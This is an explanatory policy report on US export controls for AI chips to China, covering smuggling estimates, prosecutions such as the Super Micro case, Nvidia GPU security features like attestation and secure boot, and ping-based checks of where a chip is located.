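The choice of countries is also open to question. Including Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia is fairly easy to justify, because Megaspeed operated there and local law gave the United States little help. In June 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune (2025). It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal and promised to cooperate with other governments. The Megaspeed allegations do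 not explain why Brazil is included. Critics can also object that smugglers will move to a sixth country, which BIS can add to the list only after it notices the problem.

The legal objections concern deployments made before the rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because exporting chips "for" companies headquartered in China already required a license. On a broad reading, a company may have needed a license all along for a data center it built mainly to serve one Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable."

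The companies have a good argument. They could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and supporters of tighter controls had described renting as a gap in the law. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years," in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That description suggests at least some of these rentals were lawful. The government's position is stronger where a Chinese company secretly owned the data center or was the real buyer of the chips, because BIS had required a license in such cases since 2023.

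### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025. He told Congress that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud," ABC News reports.

The bill would still matter now that BIS has its own rule. Section 744.24 regulates renting indirectly, through the export or transfer of the chips. If a chip never leaves the United States, neither occurs, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent any number of B200s in Virginia. The bill would let BIS require a license for the rental itself and give the government a firmer basis for regulating services that began before the November rule.

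The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

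## How well the restrictions hold after shipment

The November 2026 rule on renting is too new to judge. The rules on where chips may go have applied since 2022, long enough to study how many chips reached China despite them. Nobody has a count, so researchers start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many more chips got through.

### How many chips reached China

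In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate of chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. It modeled smuggling through small trading companies that buy from resellers and through cloud companies that buy in bulk and pass on part of the order. It ran the model many times with different values for the unknowns, such as the number of front companies. As a rough check, it also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable."

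The most recent full estimate of chip smuggling is *Diversion and resale*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in April 2026. It measures smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the same measure.

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
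| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI calculated its total in two ways. The first method started from a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave 700,000. The published figure combines the two results.

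The correction for undetected smuggling affects the estimate most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips. If 200,000 of the chips in known cases reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

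Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the Nvidia chips the company imported, at least 136,000, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

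The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for counting sellers from CNAS.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, so the figures are consistent with large-scale smuggling but don't prove it.

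### Compared with China's legal supply

By the end of 2025, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production, judging by the proportions Epoch AI reports. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total if Epoch AI's median estimate is right, and more than half if the top of its range is right.

China's legal purchases included almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which come to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The median estimate for smuggling is three times that. But this measure understates how useful the H20 is for running models, because it counts each H20 as 0.15 of an H100 even though an H20 can generate text for a single user just as fast. Smuggled chips therefore matter more for training models than for running them. CNAS found the same pattern for 2024, estimating that smuggling supplied 10 percent of the training capacity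 China acquired and 6 percent of its capacity for running models.

Domestic chips were a weaker substitute, at least until 2025. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips that year, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that many had defects and the supply was split among many developers. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, CNAS found only two trained on Chinese chips.

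BIS's approvals could soon matter more than smuggling. By May 2026, it had approved 879,000 chips for China. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling by a third.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly sent them on to China in unmarked boxes.

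Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, an amount news reports often give as the total smuggled. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the only specific figure they give is at least $510 million worth sent over a few weeks in April and May 2025. That would be about 16,000 chips at the average price Epoch AI assumes.

Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. The defendants had allegedly already sent the real servers to China and filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to prepare for inspections. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone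 present and confirm that the equipment works, because serial-number labels can be forged.

Prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, on December 8, 2026.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro co-founder who helped direct the orders | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office who worked with Liaw | At large |
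| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor who arranged orders and helped stage the replicas | Pleaded guilty to four counts |
| Shuwei Shao | Businessman whose companies concealed the real buyers | At large |

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the other defendants, and the plea does not establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

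The December indictment also ties the case to Megaspeed. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the men diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, among others. Prosecutors say some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missiles and radar, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its list of allegations double-counts any servers that belong to both.

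Some smaller cases have firmer evidence. Epoch AI's list includes 1,776 H100s that went through Hao Global and, according to a plea deal, are believed to have reached China. That is about 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. In early October 2026, prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, though the charge alone doesn't establish that he did.

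### What the purchase records show

Criminal cases mostly follow chips as they leave the legal supply chain. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked at Chinese government records, trade data and company registers instead. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) described three channels:

- **Universities.** Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.
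- **Southeast Asian and Indian traders.** From 2023 to 2025, 50 shipments worth $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of a single eight-chip server.
- **Hidden ownership.** C4ADS traced the owners of Megaspeed and found that some may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate the company's purchases, but it does not show that any chips were diverted.

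The first two channels add up to about $15 million, or 0.6 percent of what Company-1 spent at Super Micro. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. Its findings are more useful as evidence of who gets the chips than of the scale of the problem. A university laboratory can buy a few chips as part of an ordinary equipment contract, without needing a front company with a warehouse.

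### Budget, inspections and trackers

According to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, which would raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million. The current $122 million has to cover every kind of export that BIS polices, but equals only 5 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

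The shortage of investigators is at least as serious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) said its agents handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each. BIS now wants 290 more agents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is more plausible for fines on American companies than on traders in China. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. Much of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology.

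BIS has also imposed larger penalties. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), called the penalties under earlier administrations "anemic." *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, confirms the increase but notes that the government has slowed its training and outreach for companies. The slowdown could lead to more accidental violations.

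**On-site checks** can be effective, but an inspector needs to know what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's license and export records show how much a company has received over time, not what it should have on site today. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory, but data centers with a special BIS authorization must keep one and report twice a year. The license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, introduced in November 2026, should at least give BIS better records of who bought what.

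Trackers can follow a shipment that investigators already suspect. Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites two people who say that US authorities secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments at high risk of diversion. Investigators have long used the same method for goods such as airplane parts. People in the supply chain described a 2024 case with trackers on the boxes of Dell servers, in the packaging, and inside some of the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities do this. The trackers help build criminal cases, but they are separate from the chips, so a chip that arrives without one does not report its location to investigators.

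**Informants** may know about a scheme long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but it still needed to pass the House. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) says that BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. The bill provides no new money, so BIS could receive many good leads without having the agents to pursue them, unless Congress also approves the larger budget.

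A reward could work well in a case like Super Micro's. The alleged scheme involved employees, brokers, a logistics company and thousands of replica servers, so many people would have had to know something about it. A reward is less likely to uncover a university's purchase of eight chips.

### What Jensen Huang said about diversion

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors say Company-1 sent $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May. Also in May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. These events show that a manufacturer's assurance is weak evidence that chips aren't being diverted, though they don't show that Huang knew his statement was wrong.

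Huang's position had changed by December 2026. After House members interviewed him for 11 hours on December 1, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had gone to China. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) also cites a summary by the committee's Republicans, who say that Huang did not know or could not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had stopped because it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and sensed that the company did not want some of the boxes examined (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

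Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens but not that Megaspeed did it, and Senator Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people," according to Hendrix's transcript. Huang denied lying and said he had believed what he said at the time. In his written statement, he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling." The new indictment came five days after the hearing and contradicts his view of Megaspeed, though prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

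### Do the controls leak too much to matter?

Smuggling may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power, including chips that no Chinese company could buy legally. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the government restricted the H20. The B200, then part of Nvidia's newest generation, was widely available there. A critic can argue from this that the controls mainly enrich smugglers and deprive Nvidia of sales.

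A defender of the controls can reply that smuggled chips are a third of a small total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies that China had less than 10 percent even with them included. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power, and Chinese companies could buy as much as they could afford. Smuggled chips also resell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer may get only half as much computing for the same money. If smugglers could easily meet demand, competition among them would push that premium down.

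The evidence for higher costs is stronger than for delay. Chinese buyers could get B200s by mid-2025, so those willing to pay did not have to settle for an older generation. It is also hard to say how much of China's shortage results from US controls, because Beijing has held back imports of the H20 and H200.

Which side is right depends on what the controls are for. A company training a frontier model needs a very large number of chips in one place, so high prices and unreliable supply are a serious obstacle. A weapons laboratory may need only a few dozen chips, and C4ADS found institutes with defense ties buying roughly that many at prices a university can afford. The controls therefore probably do more to limit China's total computing power than to keep chips away from its military, although BIS has justified them largely by military use.

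None of these cases involves a chip that slowed down or stopped working because it had reached China. Buyers would be unlikely to pay a premium for chips that did. The law required a license for the shipment, but nothing in the server checked for one, so a diverted H100 works the same in Shenzhen as it would have in Malaysia. BIS has no way to turn off the chip, though it can prosecute the exporter and blacklist the distributor.

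## What shipped chips can already prove, report or refuse

An H100 smuggled into Shenzhen works normally, but Nvidia has built several control functions into it. The chip holds a secret key that identifies it, starts only with firmware that Nvidia has approved, and can send a remote party cryptographic evidence of both. Nvidia added these functions mainly to protect customers' data. It has also restricted the use of some products to protect its own sales. Export law requires none of this, but the same functions could help enforce export rules, so it matters who controls each one.

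### A key that identifies the chip

A cryptographic key is much harder to fake than a serial-number label. It consists of two related numbers, one private and one public. The holder of the private number can sign a message by using that number to compute a code from the message. Anyone with the public number can check the code but cannot work out the private number.

Nvidia's post on the H100's security says the company burns a different private key into each chip's write-once fuses. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. The private key is 384 bits long, so it has roughly 10^115 possible values, too many for anyone to find it by guessing.

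Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's security design from patents, open-source driver code and their own experiments. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, reports that only one security processor inside the chip can read the private key, so neither the driver nor the chip's owner can read it.

A valid signature shows which chip produced it, but not who owns that chip or which country it is in.

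### What the chip checks when it starts

An attacker who replaced a chip's firmware could take over the chip. Secure boot guards against this. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper, describe a "chain of trust" in which each layer of software verifies the next. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the chain works roughly like this:

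1. A program that Nvidia built permanently into the chip runs first. It checks the signature on the firmware for a small security processor. On some boards, a separate security controller makes the same check.
2. The driver, running on the host computer, puts the firmware for the GPU's system processor into memory. It tells the security processor where to find this firmware and passes on Nvidia's signature.
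3. The security processor copies the firmware and verifies the signature. The firmware runs only if the signature is valid.
4. That firmware loads and verifies the next, larger piece, which manages the chip from then on.

Nvidia computes each signature from the exact contents of the firmware, so changing a single bit makes the check fail. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

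The check mainly protects customers. In a cloud data center, many customers use the same chip one after another. Without the check, one of them could leave behind firmware that spies on the next.

Secure boot also takes some control away from the owner. In 2014, Nvidia began requiring signed firmware on some of its Maxwell gaming cards. The volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source driver, could no longer run those cards at full clock speed, because that required firmware only Nvidia could sign.

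Nvidia can use the same power to change how existing chips behave, since much of the firmware comes with new drivers. But the owner has to install the driver, so a data center in Shenzhen that suspected a new version contained a restriction could keep using the old one.

### Attestation step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to analyze scans on an H100 that belongs to a cloud company. It needs evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Attestation provides this evidence as follows:

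1. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of its firmware and important settings. Any change to the firmware produces a different fingerprint.
2. The chip combines its built-in secret with some of these fingerprints to derive a second key, the attestation key. A chip with altered firmware would end up with a different key.
3. The hospital's software sends the chip a random number and requests a report. The chip returns 64 records of fingerprints, signed with the attestation key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
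4. The software follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia. It also asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. It compares the fingerprints with the approved values that Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.
6. If everything matches, the hospital marks the chip as ready and sends its data.

In this mode, the chip runs the hospital's programs only after step 6. So current data-center GPUs can already refuse to work until they receive approval, but that approval comes from the customer who wants to use them.

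Nvidia's power to revoke certificates is similarly limited. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a smuggled H100, customers who checked the certificate would stop trusting the chip. But the chip would keep running, and an owner who never requested attestation might not notice.

The report also leaves out most of what an export official would want to know. Gu and colleagues describe it as covering firmware, configuration and the driver version. They describe nothing in it about the chip's location, the customer's identity or the model the customer is training.

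### Whom these functions protect

Attestation is part of confidential computing, an optional mode that hides a customer's data from the company running the server. In this mode, the chip encrypts the data it exchanges with the host processor, and a hardware firewall blocks the host from the chip's protected memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur cite privacy laws, including the EU's data protection regulation and the US law on health records, as one reason for the mode. They treat the server's operator as a possible attacker and the customer as the party to protect.

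In export enforcement, the customer or the owner of the chips may be the one breaking the rules. The operator can switch off the H100's confidential mode with a command and a reset, after which the chip works as an ordinary GPU. A company with smuggled chips could also never turn the mode on. It could not switch off secure boot, but secure boot checks only Nvidia's firmware and doesn't limit which AI models the company runs.

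Confidential mode can even make it harder to find out what a chip is doing. Ansari notes that the H100 has performance counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever operates the server can read them. In confidential mode the chip disables them, because their readings could reveal information about the customer's work. Under the November 2026 rule on renting, a data center operator may need to know whether a Chinese customer is recommending videos or training a language model. The operator would have less evidence if the customer used confidential mode.

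The mode has little effect on computing speed inside the chip, but it slows the connection to the host. Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes per second on early H100 systems. At that rate, filling the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory takes 20 seconds, compared with one to two seconds over a normal connection.

The versions for China have these functions too. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the minimum firmware that the H20 and H800 need for confidential mode.

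### When each function arrived

Nvidia added the functions to its data-center GPUs over several generations:

| Generation | Example | Year | What Nvidia added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | A check that the firmware is authentic |
| Turing and Ampere | T4, A100 | 2018 to 2020 | Encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defenses against attackers who deliberately cause hardware errors |
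| Hopper | H100 | 2022 | A root of trust on the chip, attestation and confidential mode |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 | Encrypted links between chips in confidential mode |

AMD's GPUs have a security processor that validates and loads firmware for the rest of the chip, according to documentation for AMD's open-source Linux driver. The driver has relied on this processor since the Vega generation of 2017, which included the MI25 data-center card.

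The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but Nvidia didn't release the software for its confidential mode until July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software. Nvidia had announced the mode in advance, but the delay still shows that a chip can be sold with a major function that stays dormant until a later software release makes it usable.

### Limits that Nvidia added for commercial reasons

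Chips that block certain uses are older than the debate about AI. When an Nvidia GPU plays a copy-protected film, it can keep the decoded picture in a closed area of memory. The display circuit is allowed to send the picture to the screen, but any other part of the chip that reads the picture triggers an error if it tries to write outside that area. Nvidia's engineers used this protection as a starting point for designing confidential computing.

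In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the program used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half, while still running games at full speed. Nvidia wanted gamers to get these cards and miners to buy a separate line of mining processors. It made the driver, the firmware and the chip verify one another so that owners could not simply delete this limiter. That May, it extended the limiter to other gaming cards.

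This was a full technical restriction on use, although miners eventually overcame it. Nvidia had also chosen a fairly easy target, because Ethereum miners all had to run the same published algorithm, while AI developers can write their programs in many ways.

**Licenses for virtual GPUs.** A data center can divide one GPU among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own smaller GPU. Nvidia charges for the software that does this. When a virtual machine starts, its driver requests a license from a server, which can be in the customer's own building. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual GPU without a license works normally for 20 minutes. The software then limits it to 15 frames per second, and to three after 24 hours. Getting a license restores full speed.

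This is also a technical restriction, and it exists in data centers today. But it depends on payment, and a licensed customer may train any model. It is part of the software for dividing GPUs, so it doesn't affect companies that use whole chips with the ordinary data-center driver.

Since late 2017, Nvidia's license for its GeForce gaming drivers has forbidden their use in data centers. The license made an exception for blockchain processing, the kind of work that Nvidia's mining limiter slowed down a little over three years later.

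Nvidia's ban on using GeForce cards in data centers is purely contractual. The cards work the same way there as they do at home, so Nvidia has to discover a breach and act on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI in breach of Nvidia's terms. It suggests that Nvidia could benefit from hardware that monitors use, because the company could then keep its cheaper cards out of the data-center market. The export rules also rely on the distinction between gaming and data-center chips when they exclude slower chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centers.

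### What no public documentation shows

No public documentation describes a data-center GPU with a geographic lock, a remote off switch controlled by the maker, or a detector for forbidden AI work. This does not prove that these functions are absent, but it is stronger evidence against those that would leave visible traces.

There is strong evidence that no geographic lock is making chips fail in China. Such a lock would be obvious. Chinese buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips, and probably hundreds of thousands of those chips are running there.

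There is also fairly good evidence that the chips don't contain a **workload detector** that slows down AI training. DeepSeek's H800s trained at about the same share of their 16-bit peak speed as Meta's H100s. A detector that only recorded activity would be harder to notice. Software can recognize AI training from data such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95 percent accuracy. But those classifiers run outside the chip, on the systems of a cooperative operator. They identify training in general, and the accuracy figure doesn't cover customers who try to disguise it.

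A **remote off switch** is the hardest to rule out, because an unused one leaves no trace in the chip's behavior. An H100 has no internet connection of its own, so a command would have to pass through the server. Most servers contain a small management computer with a separate network connection, which technicians use to update firmware or cut the power. The owner can therefore turn the machine off remotely, and so could a hacker who broke into the management computer, but this does not give Nvidia or the US government the same ability.

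Outsiders can examine only part of the design. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses in the 16-megabyte region through which a host controls an H100. About 8 percent returned a value other than zero or an error in normal mode, but only 1,042 addresses did in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published what most of these control registers do, and the team urged the company to explain the ones that remain readable in confidential mode.

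The researchers also found that the chip and the driver exchange some information unencrypted, which would let an attacker on the host track certain commands. They reported these findings to Nvidia. Such flaws matter for customers' privacy but are not evidence of a deliberate backdoor. The team was studying whether the chip protects data, so the fact that it reported no off switch is only weak evidence that none exists. Nvidia introduced firmware encryption to defend against attackers, but it also makes a thorough independent search harder.

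### China's summons of Nvidia

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. China's Ministry of State Security had warned on July 21 that some foreign chips might contain backdoors.

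*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (Geopolitechs, 2025) translates the regulator's notice, which refers to "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips but includes no test results. The notice cites calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature." Even if that were true, the H20 might not include the technology, and the notice does not identify any such function in it. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and this one required Nvidia to submit supporting documents.

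Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., followed with a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex covered on August 6 in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber writes that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He argues that any hidden control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. His example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers then found serious flaws in it.

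Reber contrasts hardwired controls with optional software that customers knowingly use, such as a phone's remote-wipe function. The mining limiter does not fit neatly into either category, because Nvidia announced it but gave owners no approved way to turn it off. It shows that Nvidia has been willing to restrict how buyers use their own chips when that suited its business. It does not contradict Reber's denial, because it was not a remote kill switch.

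Nvidia's denial that its chips contain a secret off switch is clear, but the company has a great deal to lose from the accusation, and Huang's assurance about diversion earlier that year proved unreliable. The denial is more credible because Nvidia has a commercial reason not to build such a switch, since its discovery would badly damage sales outside the United States.

The behavior of US authorities also suggests that the chips do not secretly report their location. They reportedly hid tracking devices in shipments of servers, which would have been less necessary if the chips did. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require a way of detecting smuggled chips, which suggests that they did not think existing chips had one. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a location check could use the identity key already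 in the chip, and neither the check nor the bill requires a kill switch.

The Chinese government had its own reasons to discourage purchases, including its support for domestic chipmakers. By August 12, officials had sent notices urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The concern about a backdoor has some basis, because a buyer that cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the company that signs it. But the regulator published no evidence that the H20 contains a backdoor, and no public audit has been thorough enough to rule one out.

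### Inventory as of December 2026

The dates are for Nvidia unless the table names AMD. Fleet Intelligence, in the sixth row, is Nvidia's software for helping to detect smuggled chips.

| Function | Present or absent | Since when | Who controls it | Does export law require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device identity key | Present | H100, 2022 | Nvidia installs the key and issues the certificate | No |
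| Secure boot and signed firmware | Present | Some Nvidia gaming cards since 2014; data-center cards since 2017 or earlier (Nvidia and AMD); on-chip root of trust since the H100, 2022 | The maker, which holds the signing key | No |
| Attestation | Present | H100, 2022; software since July 2023 | The customer requests it; Nvidia publishes the approved values and can revoke certificates | No |
| Confidential mode | Present, optional | H100, 2022; software since July 2023 | The server's operator | No |
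| Performance counters | Present, off in confidential mode | H100, 2022, or earlier | The server's operator | No |
| Location reporting | Available through Fleet Intelligence | In use by December 2026 | Nvidia and the server's operator | No |
| Performance cap | Present in chips made for China | A800, 2022 | Nvidia, at the factory | No, but a faster chip would need a license |
| License check on virtual GPUs | Present in software for dividing GPUs | Mid-2010s | Nvidia, which sells the licenses | No |
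| Mining limiter | Gaming cards only | 2021 | Nvidia | No |
| Ban on data-center use | Contract term for gaming drivers | Late 2017 | Nvidia, by enforcing the contract | No |
| Geographic lock | Not documented; strong evidence that none is operating | – | – | No |
| Detection of forbidden AI work | Not documented; good evidence against a detector that slows training | – | – | No |
| Remote off switch held by the maker | Not documented; Nvidia denies it, but nobody has shown it absent | – | – | No |

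## Checking where a chip is

An H100 has a built-in key that lets it prove its identity remotely, but the proof is the same whether the chip is in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. To learn where the chip is, a verifier also has to time its answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly enough must be near the verifier.

Delay-based, or ping-based, location verification estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to a "ping," a short message sent by another computer. Nvidia already uses reply times to estimate where some of its chips are, and Congress may soon require some kind of location check for exported AI chips.

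### How a reply time limits the distance

The verifier needs servers at known places, called landmarks, and a registry that lists each chip's public key and intended location. A check then works like this:

1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
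4. It repeats the exchange several times and keeps the shortest time, because a busy network can only add delay.
5. The verifier converts that time into a maximum distance and compares it with the location in the registry.

As in attestation, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The signature prevents another computer, closer to the landmark, from answering in the chip's place.

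Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers:

**Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur replies to the Singapore landmark in 8 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 800 kilometers from Singapore, so it is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable.

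| Fastest reply to Singapore | Maximum distance | What the verifier learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 8 ms | 800 km | It may be in Kuala Lumpur (310 km) but is not in Shenzhen |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | It is not in Shenzhen but could be on Hainan, a Chinese island province (2,000 km) |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | It could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection |

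The chip is usually much closer than the distance limit, because cables bend and routers add delay. The time the chip spends computing the signature also raises the limit. If signing takes 5 of the 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers, so the 800-kilometer limit is correct but looser than necessary. Slow signing could make the check useless, since 100 milliseconds would add 10,000 kilometers to the limit. The chip therefore needs firmware that can give a short, quick reply.

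More landmarks narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometers of that city. Places near a border need closer landmarks. Hanoi is a little over 100 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a local landmark within about a millisecond.

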